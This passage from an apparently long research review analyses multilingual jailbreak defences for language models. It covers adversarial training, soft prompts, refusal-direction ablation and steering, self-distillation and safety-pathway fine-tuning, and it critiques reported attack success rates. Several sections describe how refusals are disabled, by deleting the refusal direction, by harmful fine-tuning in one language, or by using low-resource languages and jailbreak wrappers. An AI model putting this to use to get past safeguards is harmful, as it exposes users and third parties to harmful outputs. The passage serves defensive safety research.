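| Amharic | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Mandarin (held out) | 5.5 | 6.9 | 5.7 | 2.0 | 47 |
| Greek (held out) | 5.9 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 0.1 | 28 |
| Vietnamese (held out) | 5.8 | 3.3 | 1.9 | 0.4 | 64 |

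Multilingual training with English conversations gave the lowest ASR in every language except Amharic, where the difference is negligible. With translated conversations, the ASR in Mandarin rose slightly. Dunca and colleagues blame the poor translations, which seems plausible. But across all nine languages, the two multilingual versions differ by only about one successful prompt in a hundred, so chance could explain much of the gap.

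According to the paper, both multilingual models reduced ASR in the trained languages by an average of 75% compared with the original model, and by 71% compared with English-only training. The published rates do not support this. Adding up the rates in each group of languages gives these reductions from the original model:

| Reduction in pooled ASR (%) | Multilingual, translated chat | Multilingual, English chat |
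|---|---|---|
| Six trained languages | 57 | 67 |
| Three held-out languages | 48 | 85 |
| All nine languages | 53 | 75 |

The 75% reduction therefore applies to all nine languages, but only to the model with English conversations. The 71% reduction applies to the same model and languages, with English-only training as the baseline. The reduction is considerably smaller for the version with translated conversations, which is the full method Dunca and colleagues set out to test.

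### Did the English-only model overfit?

English-only training raised the attack success rate from 4.7% to 7.0% in English, from 4.5% to 6.1% in Spanish and from 5.5% to 6.9% in Mandarin. Dunca and colleagues suggest that the model overfitted to the English jailbreak data, learning a narrow set of patterns that left it more vulnerable to other attacks.

The results don't fit that explanation, under which English should have improved while other languages fell behind. The rate rose most in English and fell most in Greek, which this model never trained on. It also fell in Korean, Arabic, Vietnamese and Amharic, and the mean over all nine languages fell slightly, from 4.1% to 3.6%.

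Overfitting to the wording of the training prompts, rather than to English, might explain a higher ASR on HarmBench's English prompts, but not the improvement in Greek. The training prompts were also mostly plain requests, much like the test prompts. When Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama-3 on similar English data, its ASR for direct requests fell from 8.6% to zero.

Chance is a simpler explanation for the increases. The rise in English is about two more successes among 100 prompts. If the two models' results were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 3.3 percentage points, which is larger than the rise. Scoring the same replies 20 times reduces randomness in the judge but does not add prompts. Each version was also trained only once. The reduction in Greek, from about six successes to one, could be partly chance for the same reasons.

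Other defences give little reason to expect that English-only training on activations makes other languages less safe. *DeepRefusal*, the method in *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025), randomly deletes a model's refusal direction during training, so that the model must learn to refuse without it. This reduced ASR in Chinese, French, Tamil, Marathi and Malayalam without language-specific changes. *AnchorRep* (2026) builds a defence from a refusal direction extracted from English prompts. In a test with 100 prompts each in English, Spanish and Chinese, the defence closed the safety gaps in Mistral-7B, where 12% of the Spanish prompts had succeeded, and left Llama-3-8B essentially unchanged. The researchers classified all 1,200 replies by hand because they considered automatic judges unreliable for this purpose.

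The lower ASR after multilingual training is harder to attribute to chance. Across the nine languages, about 37 of 900 prompts succeeded before training, 32 after English-only training and 9 after multilingual training with English conversations. The prompts in different languages may be translations of the same requests, which would make them fewer than 900 independent tests, but a difference this large probably reflects a real change in the model.

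### What MULBERE cannot separate

The languages may not have caused that change, because the multilingual models also received far more adversarial training. The researchers ran the full procedure once for the English-only model and six times for each multilingual model. Conversations followed every round, so the multilingual models had more of those too.

The English results suggest that the extra rounds may matter. All three trained models learned from the same English attacks, yet the ASR in English was 7.0% after English-only training and 2.6% or 2.7% after multilingual training. The other five rounds must have helped, perhaps because they added new languages or simply because they gave the model more practice at refusing. Running six rounds of adversarial training in English would help to distinguish these explanations, ideally with new seeds in the additional rounds so that the model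 does not see the same requests repeatedly.

The original Llama-2 also had little room to improve in English. Only 4.7% of harmful prompts succeeded against it, so a 75% reduction means that about three more prompts in a hundred failed. Sheshadri and colleagues found that no direct requests succeeded against the same model, even with the HarmBench judge. The two studies may have sampled different parts of HarmBench, which contains 200 standard requests, along with others that ask for copyrighted text or come with background material. Percentage reductions are hard to rely on when the baseline is zero in one study and 4.7% in another.

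The measurements in Swahili and Amharic are close to meaningless. For harmless requests, a correct judge should presumably detect that the model has answered, but HarmBench's judge had an accuracy of zero in both languages. It also found almost no successful attacks, so it was probably outputting "no" nearly every time, regardless of the reply. Poor translations could also have made some of the test prompts unintelligible. So the low starting attack success rates of 0.5% and 0.4% do not show that Llama-2 was safe in these languages, and the training had no measurable weakness to correct.

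The judge may also miss many harmful answers in Arabic and Greek. If it flagged only a quarter of those in Arabic, the true starting rate would be about 18% rather than 4.5%. The relative reduction would still be correct if the judge missed the same share before and after training. But training might change the language or style of the replies, and therefore the judge's error rate.

Dunca and colleagues tested only translated direct requests, because they wanted to know what risk an ordinary user faces. The results may not extend to users who try to get around the refusals. In *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025) tested six models in ten languages and found that languages with more training text were safer for ordinary requests but more vulnerable to adversarial ones. An improvement on direct requests could therefore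 give the wrong impression of which languages need more work.

The study does not measure over-refusal either. Accuracy on MMLU stayed about the same or rose slightly in the four languages tested, but a model can answer multiple-choice questions well and still refuse too many ordinary requests. Xhonneux and colleagues noticed this with R2D2, whose developers had used the chat format in safety tests but not in the main tests of ability. R2D2 often refused harmless requests in the chat format, particularly when they resembled HarmBench prompts in grammar. MULBERE's conversations should reduce this risk, but it has no matched harmless prompts like those in MSafeTemp.

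### Training a prompt and leaving the weights alone

*Multilingual Collaborative Defense for Large Language Models* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) freezes the model's weights and trains a soft prompt, a sequence of embeddings that the model processes together with the user's request. The soft prompt plays the same role as a written safety instruction but need not correspond to any words. Multilingual Collaborative Defense (MCD) uses a fixed set of translated requests, so it has no inner attack. The paper is relevant here because it includes comparisons that MULBERE lacks.

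Two of MCD's losses move harmful requests towards refusal and harmless ones away from it, using directions in the model's activations. A third brings the languages closer together:

L_m = Σᵢ d(hᵢ, mean of hⱼ over all j ≠ i),

where hᵢ is the model's internal representation of a request in language *i* and *d* is a distance. If four languages already have similar representations and Irish has a different one, most of the pressure is on Irish. A final term limits other changes to the representations. During training, each language takes a turn as the "centre" while the rest act as assistants.

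Li and colleagues trained in English, Danish, Korean, Greek and Irish. They tested each language on 100 direct requests from AdvBench, another collection of harmful prompts, and classified the replies with Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier. The comparison includes DRO, an earlier soft-prompt method for a single language, and two variants that use DRO's training settings with multilingual data.

| Mean ASR on AdvBench (%) | OpenChat-3.5 | Mistral-Instruct-v0.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
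|---|---|---|---|
| No safety prompt | 68.2 | 80.8 | 17.4 |
| Written safety prompt | 28.4 | 59.4 | 18.2 |
| DRO | 28.0 | 26.6 | 24.6 |
| DRO settings, mixed languages | 17.2 | 25.8 | 20.4 |
| DRO settings, parallel languages | 19.0 | 25.8 | 10.0 |
| MCD | 11.4 | 11.8 | 6.0 |

For Mistral, multilingual data alone hardly improved on DRO, while MCD more than halved the ASR. Multilingual data alone did help the other two models, and MCD reduced their ASR further. On a second set of requests, MaliciousInstruct, both multilingual variants did better than DRO on all three models. The extra languages seem useful, but how the method combines them matters at least as much.

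The averages don't show the large differences between languages. With MCD, OpenChat still gave harmful answers to 33 of the 100 Greek AdvBench prompts, compared with 2 in English. A soft prompt also protects a model only when the developer controls the model's input. Anyone running an open model can leave the soft prompt out, while removing refusals from the weights takes at least some work.

### Attackers that learn

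Newer methods replace a fixed attack such as GCG with a second language model that learns to write attacks. In self-play, this attacker earns a reward when the defending model gives a harmful answer, the defender earns one for staying safe, and both improve together. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) compares a defender trained this way with one trained against a static attacker, and reports a further 17.33% improvement in safety robustness.

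The variety of attacks matters as much as their success rate, because a defender soon stops learning from an attacker that repeats a single trick. *GPT-Red* (2026) trained one attacker against several different defenders at once, which produced more diverse attacks than the single defender used in early experiments. During training, the attacker found a strategy, the defender learned to resist it, and the attacker moved on to another. The defender can also improve so quickly that the attacker stops learning. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) prevents this by training the attacker on a curriculum before training it against the defender. *ReSI* (2026) goes further and chooses the attack sources, training method and data mix anew in each round.

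An attacker that can write any text could in principle discover that a request works better in Yoruba, but only if it writes good Yoruba and the judge that assigns rewards can evaluate the answer. A judge like MULBERE's would give almost no reward for successful attacks in Swahili or Amharic, so the attacker would learn to avoid those languages even if the defender were weak in them. Training would then appear to have converged even though the weakness remained.

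No 2026 study appears to have used self-play across languages to teach a model to refuse. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a systematic review, groups existing methods by whether they adapt the data, the training objective or the model's internal mechanisms, and has no separate category for adversarial training.

The closest match to the multilingual min-max objective is a method for training guards, the separate classifiers that screen prompts or replies. DuoGuard, from *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens* (2025), pairs a guard with a model that generates training data in several languages. According to *MrGuard* (2025), the method updates both together over repeated rounds. The guard had a higher average F1 than the other guards in its comparison across English, French, Spanish and German. All four languages have plenty of text, so the method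 remains untested in the languages where good attacks are hardest to generate.

*HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) uses human attackers. Each week, they have four days to attack an AI agent protected by two guards, one for prompts and one for replies. The developers then spend three days retraining the guards on the successful attacks, assigning each attack to the guard that should have stopped it. This supplies new attacks without a GCG-style search, and the reply guard is meant to work in many languages. But the guards can learn only from the attacks that people submit, so the training data will contain little in languages that few participants speak, even if the guards are weak in those languages.

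## Transfer to languages left out of training

People speak thousands of languages, but even MSafeTemp has training data in only 44, so developers depend on refusals transferring to the rest. Refusals often do transfer. MSafeTemp, MULBERE and English-only training in RefusEU generally lowered the attack success rate (ASR) in languages outside their training data.

But refusals do not always carry over to languages left out of training. In one experiment below, fine-tuning on refusals in four languages almost eliminated failures in Italian and Thai, but the model still failed on half of the harmful prompts in Swahili. For a refusal to carry over to a new language, the request has to produce the internal signal that the model associates with harm, and that signal has to lead to a refusal. Researchers have looked at both steps inside the model.

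### The refusal direction

At layer *k* of a model, the refusal direction that developers deleted from RefusEU's starting models is

r_k = (mean of h_k(x) over harmful prompts) − (mean of h_k(x) over harmless prompts),

where h_k(x) is the list of numbers that represents prompt *x* at that layer. Whatever the two sets of prompts have in common, such as their language, mostly cancels out in the subtraction. Researchers can also add the direction to a model's activations, which should make the model refuse more often.

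In *Refusal Direction Is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested deleting and adding the refusal direction in 14 languages. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, reports their finding that removing the English direction almost completely disabled refusals in other languages. Directions from German, Chinese and Thai worked about as well, and the directions for different languages were roughly parallel. According to Wang and colleagues, translated requests still get through because the model's representations of harmful and harmless prompts are often poorly separated outside English, so a harmful request may produce little of the refusal signal.

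Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language of the 14, and transfer to it was limited. Ivanova tested whether Yoruba was a special case by repeating the experiment on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with three more languages: Belarusian, which is close to Russian; Bashkir, a Turkic language with about 1.1 million native speakers; and Tajik, which is close to Persian but is written in Cyrillic. The table shows how often the model complied with harmful prompts. The last column is a silhouette score, which is higher when harmful and harmless prompts form more distinct clusters.

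| Language | Compliance (%) | Compliance with English direction added (%) | Separation of harmful and harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9 | – | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 24.7 | 1 | 0.169 |
| Yoruba | 61.5 | – | 0.085 |
| Tajik | 92.0 | 43 | 0.065 |
| Bashkir | 87.9 | 41 | 0.046 |

Adding the English direction more than halved compliance in Tajik and Bashkir, two languages in which the model almost never refused on its own. The link from signal to refusal therefore at least partly exists in these languages. The signal itself seems to be missing, as the low separation scores also suggest.

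Removing the direction computed from Belarusian prompts raised compliance in English to 93%. Removing the Tajik direction raised it only to 33%, and removing the Bashkir direction raised it to 6%, barely above the starting rate. The Bashkir result would be expected if the model hardly refuses in Bashkir. The average difference between harmful and harmless Bashkir prompts would then mostly reflect their topics, so removing it would have little effect on refusals.

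Compliance was already so high in Tajik and Bashkir that it had little room to rise, so Ivanova also calculated a normalised effect,

Δ = (c_after − c_before) / (1 − c_before),

where *c* is the compliance rate. A value of 1 means that removing the direction eliminated every remaining refusal. Removing the English direction in Belarusian raised compliance from 0.24 to 0.99, so Δ is 0.75/0.76, or about 0.99. The Tajik direction had a Δ of zero in Tajik, and the Bashkir direction had a Δ of −1.30 in Bashkir. The negative value looks dramatic but is not very precise, since only 12% of Bashkir prompts got a refusal to begin with and a change of one percentage point in compliance shifts Δ by about 0.08.

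These results come from one model, and "compliance" here means any reply that is not a refusal. In Belarusian, the model complied with 24% of the prompts before any intervention, but its attack success rate was only 16%. Some of the replies counted in the 92% compliance rate for Tajik may also have been useless.

### How much of the English signal survives

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, measured the signal directly in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They translated a set of harmful questions by machine and had native speakers correct the translations. The native speakers then wrote a second version of each question that would sound natural in their own communities. The researchers computed a separate direction for each language and asked how much of the English direction it contains:

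retained component = 100 × (r_en · r_ℓ) / (r_en · r_en).

Suppose that harmful wording shifts the activations by (4, 0) in English and by (1, 2) in another language. The retained component is 100 × 4/16 = 25%, which means the other language's shift goes a quarter as far along the English direction as the English shift does. Most of the other language's shift is perpendicular to that direction.

In Mistral, Llama and Qwen2.5 models, the retained component at layer 16 was between −8% and 9% for every language except Swahili in Llama, where it was about 27%. On the same literal translations, Swahili scored −7% in Mistral and −1% in Qwen2.5, so the result depends on the model as well as the language. A simple classifier could easily separate harmful from harmless English prompts by their activations, so the low values can't be explained by the lack of a clear English signal.

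Cultural wording made little difference to the directions. Those for literal and localised questions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.95, where 1 means parallel. Oppong and colleagues did find that the two versions activate the English direction to different degrees, and they consider both language and wording to be causes of failure. But in most cases the literal translations had already lost over 90% of the English signal, so wording is very unlikely to be the main problem.

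They conclude that current multilingual safety is "superficial", which goes somewhat further than their evidence because they studied activations, not answers. A model might refuse without using the English direction, or the signal might become stronger in layers after the one they report. Ivanova's analysis, for example, used layer 30 of a larger Qwen model. Still, the results suggest that prompts in these languages often produce little of the signal that refusal training in English relies on.

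### Teaching a model with its own English

One response is to train the model to connect a request in another language with its English meaning. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for this called Multilingual Self-Distillation (MSD). The teacher is a frozen copy of the student that gets extra information, rather than a stronger model.

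For a harmful prompt in Bengali, the student receives only the Bengali text, while the teacher also receives the English version and an instruction to reason in English before answering in Bengali. Averaged over ten languages, Llama-3-8B failed on 21.2% of MultiJail prompts without this help and on 3.8% with it. Training then moves the student towards the answers it would give with the help.

The core loss compares the two sets of predictions at every token of a reply *y*:

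L = E [ (1/T) Σₜ KL( p_S(· | x_ℓ, y_<t) ‖ p_T(· | x_ℓ, x_en, C, y_<t) ) ].

Here p_S and p_T are the student's and teacher's probabilities for the next token, x_ℓ is the prompt in language ℓ, x_en is its English version and C is the instruction. T is the length of the reply, and y_<t is the part of it before token *t*. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(p_S ‖ p_T) = Σᵥ p_S(v) log (p_S(v) / p_T(v)),

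summed over all possible next tokens *v*. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical.

Suppose that only two tokens are possible, one that begins a refusal and one that begins a harmful answer. If the student gives the refusal a probability of 0.1 and the teacher gives it 0.9, the divergence is about 1.76. When the student's probability rises to 0.8, the divergence falls to about 0.04. The student learns from the teacher's probabilities instead of copying written refusals, so MSD needs translated prompts but no translated replies.

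The student generates the reply *y* in on-policy MSD, so training covers the mistakes that the student makes, whereas the teacher generates it in off-policy MSD.

Qin and colleagues also give each token a weight, because a few words usually decide whether a reply is a refusal:

wₜ = (1 − Hₜ / log K) × (1 − p_S(yₜ*)).

Hₜ is the entropy of the teacher's distribution over its K = 32 most likely tokens, a measure of its uncertainty, and yₜ* is the teacher's most likely token. The weight is large when Hₜ is low and the student gives yₜ* a low probability. If the teacher gives yₜ* a probability near 1 and the student gives it 0.1, the weight is about 0.9. The researchers then rescale the weights to average 1 over each reply.

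### Transfer to Swahili

Qin and colleagues trained four models on harmful prompts in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali from XSafety, the dataset that Zhang and colleagues had used for distillation. They tested the models on MultiJail in ten languages, six of which were not in the training data. They also trained models with the ordinary methods on the same prompts, using replies written by GPT-4o. The study is unusually helpful here because the languages stay the same and only the training signal changes.

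The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B. ASR here includes invalid replies as well as harmful ones. MMMLU is a multilingual version of MMLU, with four possible answers per question. ORPO is a variant of DPO that doesn't need a frozen copy of the model. MPO is a multilingual safety method meant to make the model's preference for safe replies as strong in other languages as in English.

| Llama-3-8B (%) | ASR, Swahili | Mean ASR, five other unseen languages | MMMLU, all languages | MMMLU, Swahili |
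|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 69.5 | 20.8 | 48.2 | 36.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 50.8 | 3.6 | 17.7 | 13.7 |
| DPO | 53.3 | 3.6 | 41.5 | 17.4 |
| ORPO | 77.5 | 3.7 | 34.9 | 12.8 |
| MPO | 14.9 | 11.5 | 47.9 | 35.9 |
| Off-policy MSD | 6.0 | 3.9 | 46.6 | 34.1 |
| On-policy MSD | 4.1 | 2.2 | 48.2 | 36.3 |

On-policy MSD cut the attack success rate in Swahili from 69.5% to 4.1% without any Swahili in training, while ORPO raised it. On a second set of 500 prompts, on-policy MSD cut the rate from 65.2% to 2.8%, and DPO raised it slightly to 68.2%.

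In the other five unseen languages (Italian, Vietnamese, Korean, Thai and Javanese), the ordinary methods transferred well. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO did slightly better than off-policy MSD and only a little worse than on-policy MSD. In Javanese, which Deng and colleagues also class as low-resource, ORPO had the lowest ASR of any method, at 1.3%. MSD's large advantage in the ten-language average therefore comes mainly from Swahili, and it is too broad to say that MSD helps in "unseen low-resource languages".

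Supervised fine-tuning is also a weak baseline because it reduced the MMMLU score from 48.2% to 17.7%, with scores of only about 5% in German and French. Random guessing would score 25%, so the model had probably stopped giving valid answers to many questions, much like ChatGPT on XNLI after training on refusals. The fine-tuning data contained no general examples, which may have made the drop larger.

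Supervised fine-tuning, DPO and ORPO all reduced the model's MMMLU score in Swahili to well below chance, while MPO and MSD left it almost unchanged (last column of the table). If training damaged the model's Swahili, some of the remaining "attack successes" in that language could be unusable answers.

Qin and colleagues say that invalid answers were negligible for models other than Qwen, but their published breakdown covers only the two Qwen models after MSD. The claim is hard to accept for the untrained Llama, because Zhang and colleagues had earlier found 12.5% unsafe and about 10% invalid answers on the same prompts. Together these are close to the 21.2% that Qin and colleagues report for their combined measure, so nearly half of the untrained model's failures may have been invalid answers. The improvement in Swahili is too consistent to dismiss, but it is unknown how much of it reflects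 fewer unsafe answers.

Qwen3-8B's ASR in Swahili fell from 94.9% to 63.8% after off-policy MSD, and most of the remainder came from invalid answers (57.1 points) rather than harmful ones (6.7 points). In one example, the trained model recognised in its English reasoning that the request was harmful, then wrote a Swahili answer that made no sense. The original model had misread the same question as one about wedding contributions. Better refusal training cannot do much about these invalid answers, because the model first needs to learn more Swahili.

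### Which part of the signal matters

The on-policy experiments on Llama-3-8B also varied the teacher's input. The trained student's average ASR was 2.0% when the teacher received both the English prompt and the instruction to reason in English, 7.0% with only the English prompt, and 8.0% with only the instruction. Giving the teacher a ready-made refusal worked worst, with an ASR of 11.6% and an MMMLU score of 18.6%. Qin and colleagues suggest that this encourages a shortcut in which the student can learn to produce refusals without connecting them to what the prompt means.

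The token weights matter less. Without them, the average ASR was 3.3%, still below the 6.1% of the best ordinary method. English is not essential as the teacher's extra language. For Qwen3-8B, the average ASR was 11.8% with Chinese and 10.0% with English.

Other measurements fit the idea that MSD builds a connection extending to new languages. After training, the divergence between Llama's student and teacher had fallen by 34% in the four training languages and by 30% in the six unseen ones. By contrast, a training-free method that steered Llama with a shared refusal direction left its average ASR at 22.4%, slightly above where it started. Ivanova's experiment shows that adding such a direction can produce refusals, but it evidently doesn't always work well as a defence.

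MSD takes about twice as long per epoch as supervised fine-tuning because the model has to write replies during training, but this extra time does not explain its advantage. When Qin and colleagues gave each method 30 minutes on one processor, Llama's average ASR was 2.7% with MSD, 11.1% with DPO and 12.3% with supervised fine-tuning.

Over-refusal is a bigger uncertainty because the study reports no refusal rates for harmless requests, XSafety contains no matched harmless prompts, and stable MMMLU scores cannot rule it out.

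### Finding the shared pathways

Another approach is to find the parts of the model that produce refusals in several languages and train only those. In *Who Bridges Safety?*, Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) first score how much each neuron contributes, in each language, to refusals of 802 harmful prompts and to ordinary answers to 1,000 harmless ones. They keep the neurons that rank in the top 3% of their layer for harmful prompts but not for harmless ones.

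They then look for connections between these neurons in neighbouring layers. Two neurons are connected if they tend to be active together on harmful prompts, and more so than on harmless ones, or if changing one has an unusually large effect on the other. To measure this effect, the researchers replace a neuron's activation with its average on harmless prompts and compare the change in the next layer with the change from doing the same to randomly chosen neurons outside the safety set.

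The connected neurons form a language's "safety pathways", and those that also belong to the English pathways are shared. Switching off the shared pathways raised the attack success rate on non-English prompts in AdvBench-x, a translated version of AdvBench, from 31.4% to 52.7% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 32.5% to 91.7% in Qwen3-8B. Switching off an equal number of random pathways changed the rate by about 0.2 percentage points in each model.

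The connections seem to matter as well as the neurons. When Miao and colleagues switched off neurons in Qwen3-8B that had similar importance scores but were not part of any pathway, the ASR rose far less. Oddly, switching off all of a language's safety pathways raised the ASR to only 82.7%, less than switching off just the shared ones did, so the effects of these interventions don't simply add up.

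The researchers translated harmful English prompts and their safe replies into other languages for training. They then fine-tuned only the parameters of the English safety pathways, less than 1% of each model. They also trained a version on English data alone, which they describe as training only on a high-resource language.

| Mean ASR (%) | AdvBench-x | MultiJail |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, before training | 3.80 | 12.32 |
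| Gemma-2-9B, English only | 1.16 | 3.87 |
| Gemma-2-9B, English and translations | 0.19 | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 22.79 | 15.17 |
| Qwen3-8B, English only | 5.88 | 23.39 |
| Qwen3-8B, English and translations | 1.82 | 8.29 |

Training on English alone gave Gemma about 73% of the total improvement on AdvBench-x and 84% on MultiJail. The same training helped Qwen on AdvBench-x but appears to have made it less safe on MultiJail.

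That apparent increase may be a mistake in the paper. Elsewhere, Miao and colleagues give Qwen's starting rates as 14.42% on AdvBench-x and 28.11% on MultiJail, for a slightly larger set of languages. These figures would make more sense if the table's two starting rates had been swapped. In that case, English-only training would have left the ASR on MultiJail almost unchanged, at 23.39% compared with 22.79%. Either way, training on English alone did little for Qwen on MultiJail, while adding translations clearly helped.

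The researchers also left one language at a time out of Gemma's training data. The ASR on MultiJail in the missing language still fell from 10.10% to 3.87%, averaged over the five languages they tried. In Korean, it fell to 1.90%, almost as low as the 1.59% when Korean was in the training data. In Bengali, it fell to 7.30%, compared with 4.13% when Bengali was included. The Bengali comparison is rough because the paper gives two starting rates for Gemma, 13.02% and 20.32%. Korean has no close relative among the training languages, so similarity between languages cannot fully explain why it did better.

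Choosing the right parameters to train seems to matter a lot for Qwen and much less for the other models. On MultiJail, Qwen's ASR was 24.5% after ordinary fine-tuning of the whole model and 8.3% after training only the pathways. LoRA matched pathway training on MultiJail for Gemma and was only one point worse for Llama. Ordinary fine-tuning and LoRA used a higher learning rate and more epochs, so these comparisons are not exact. Qwen's refusal rate on XSTest, a test of harmless prompts that sound unsafe, rose from 1.6% to 5.6%, while the rates for Gemma and Llama fell.

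Automated judging is another weakness, especially in the languages of most interest. GPT-4o and Llama Guard 3 agreed on 97% of replies in English but only 67% in Bengali and 65% in Swahili. Both judges rated the trained models safer than the originals, but differences of one or two points in these languages mean little.

### When to add languages and when to change the signal

Miao and colleagues give a simple approximation of when training in one language should help another. Suppose that a model trains on the English loss plus α times the loss in language ℓ. After one small step of size η, the loss in language ℓ changes by about

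ΔL_ℓ ≈ −η (g_ℓ · g_en + α ‖g_ℓ‖²).

Here g_en and g_ℓ are the gradients of the two losses with respect to the shared parameters. The first term is the effect of the English examples, and the second is the effect of examples in language ℓ.

If g_en is (3, 0) and g_ℓ is (1, 2), the first term is 3, so English training also reduces the loss in the other language. If g_ℓ is (0, 2), the first term is zero and English training has no effect on that loss. If g_ℓ is (−1, 2), the first term is −3 and English training increases the loss. With α equal to 1, the language's own examples contribute 5, 4 and 5 respectively, so they reduce the loss even when English training does not.

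Poppi and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuning a model on harmful data in one language can weaken its refusals in others. This suggests that languages share at least some of the parameters involved in refusals. An attacker who can fine-tune a model may therefore need harmful data in only one language.

Adding languages to the training pool helps most when English training transfers only weakly to a language. Qwen3-8B is the best example, since translations reduced its ASR on MultiJail from 23.4% to 8.3%. Gemma gained much less from them, so covering every language would be harder to justify for such a model. The translated data may also have contained more examples in total, so even Qwen's improvement may not be due entirely to the added languages.

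A better training signal helps more when the model understands a language and refuses reliably in English but does not carry those refusals over to that language. Llama-3-8B in Swahili seems to be such a case. Oppong and colleagues found an unusually strong English signal for Swahili in a Llama model, though evidently not strong enough to produce refusals without further training. With the same prompts in the same four languages, changing only the training signal lowered the ASR from 50.8% to 4.1%, a larger change than adding languages produced in any of the other experiments here.

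Qin and colleagues did not vary the number of training languages, so it is unclear how much Arabic and Bengali contributed to the result in Swahili. Training MSD with one non-English language and then with four, using the same number of prompts each time, would help to answer this. Neither Qin and colleagues nor Miao and colleagues included languages like Bashkir or Tajik, in which the Qwen model hardly ever refused. Adding these two to the test would help to show whether robustness transfers to such languages.

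Before training, a developer can get some idea of which remedy a language needs by giving the model each harmful prompt with its English translation and an instruction to reason in English. If the model then refuses in the user's language, it already has most of the abilities it needs, and a method like MSD is worth trying. If it recognises the harm but cannot write a coherent reply, it needs more pretraining in that language. If it still complies, its English refusals are too weak to transfer.

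## Learning the attack instead of the harm

A model that refuses a request in many languages may still answer it when it is presented differently. Before any MSafeTemp training, Apertus-v1.5-8B, one of the models in *How I Aligned Your Model*, gave harmful answers to only 1.8% of localised HarmBench requests, but to 24.6% of such requests inside jailbreak wrappers. It also refused fewer harmless requests inside wrappers, 8.7% compared with 25.1% of the plain ones. The wrappers made refusal less likely whether or not the request was harmful, so this model's refusals seem to depend partly on what a prompt looks like.

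Training on known attacks can create the same dependence. A model has overfitted to known attacks if it learns to refuse the attack forms in its training pool without getting much better at recognising harm.

### What counts as overfitting

A simple measure of overfitting to known attacks is the gap

G = ASR on held-out attack forms − ASR on trained attack forms,

with both attack success rates (ASRs) measured after training. But the same gap can arise in very different ways, so a study also needs to report the rates from before training. All three of these invented models have a gap of 28 points:

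| | ASR on trained forms (%) | ASR on held-out forms (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 → 2 | 40 → 30 |
| Model B | 10 → 2 | 38 → 30 |
| Model C | 40 → 2 | 20 → 30 |

Model A became more resistant mainly to the attacks in its training data, and somewhat to others. Model B shows no overfitting, because held-out attacks already succeeded 28 points more often than the training attacks before training, and training lowered both success rates equally. Model C became more vulnerable to attacks that were not in its training data.

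Overfitting to attack forms is different from memorising prompts or failing in a new language. A model that has memorised a role play about phishing may fail on one about extortion, even though the attack form is the same. To isolate the effect of the attack form, researchers can take requests that appear nowhere in the training data, write each one in a trained form and in a held-out form, and keep the language the same.

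Few studies do all of this. Dunca and colleagues suspected overfitting when English-only latent training raised the ASR in some languages, but they tested only direct requests, so they held out no attack form. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared guard models on 1,300 public prompts and 145 prompts written for the study. Every guard did worse on the new prompts. Qwen3Guard-8B had the best overall accuracy, but its accuracy fell by 57.2 points on the new prompts, while Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's fell by only 6.5. The researchers suspect overfitting to public benchmarks, perhaps because some public prompts were in the guards' training data. But the new prompts may also have been harder or used unfamiliar attack forms, so it is unclear whether the guards had memorised prompts, learned particular forms, or neither.

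### How a shared feature becomes a shortcut

Suppose that every harmful prompt in a pool has the stilted wording of machine translation, while native speakers wrote the harmless ones. A model can then lower its training loss by refusing harmful requests or by refusing stilted wording. As a toy example, let the model refuse with probability

σ(−2 + h + f),

where *h* is added only if the request is harmful and *f* only if the wording is stilted. With neither, the model refuses 12% of the time. Training then raises *h* + *f* to 6, so the model refuses the harmful training prompts with probability σ(4), or 98%.

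The training loss is the same for any *h* and *f* that add up to 6, but the model's behavior on other prompts is not:

| Chance of refusal (%) | h = 6, f = 0 | h = 1.2, f = 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, stilted wording | 98 | 98 |
| Harmful, natural wording | 98 | 31 |
| Harmless, stilted wording | 12 | 94 |
| Harmless, natural wording | 12 | 12 |

The outcome depends partly on how strongly the model represents each feature. If stilted wording produces a signal twice as strong as harm does, the weight on wording grows twice as fast during training, and each unit of that weight has twice the effect. Since both start from zero, *f* ends up four times as large as *h*, which gives the values in the right-hand column.

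This could make overfitting worse in languages where a model represents harm poorly. In Ivanova's experiments, harmful and harmless prompts were much harder to separate in Tajik and Bashkir than in English. In such languages, a feature of the wording might easily be stronger than the signal of harm.

A feature shared by the harmful training prompts is useful as a shortcut only if the harmless ones mostly lack it. Nearly all the pools described so far use one language per prompt, but ordinary conversations do too, so refusing single-language prompts would not lower the loss. Because these pools contain no mixed-language prompts, training on them never rewards the model for refusing harmful ones, though it may still refuse them if it recognises the harm.

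MULBERE may allow a more direct shortcut. In the version with the lowest average ASR, the harmful prompts were in six languages, but the ordinary conversations were all in English. Based on the paper's description of the data, the model could have fitted the non-English part by refusing every prompt not in English. Its multiple-choice scores in other languages held up, which is some evidence against this, but only a test of over-refusal could rule it out.

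The crudest shortcut a model can learn is to refuse everything. In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026) fine-tuned five models on Arabic refusals alone. Three of the models refused more than 80% of harmless prompts within ten training steps of 32 examples each, and the other two passed 80% within 30 steps.

The toy example also suggests that adding harmful prompts with natural wording would help. When *h* is 1.2, the model refuses these only 31% of the time, so each has a loss of about 1.17, compared with 0.02 for a harmful prompt with stilted wording. Most of the next updates would therefore raise *h*. Adding harmless prompts with stilted wording would help too, by lowering *f*.

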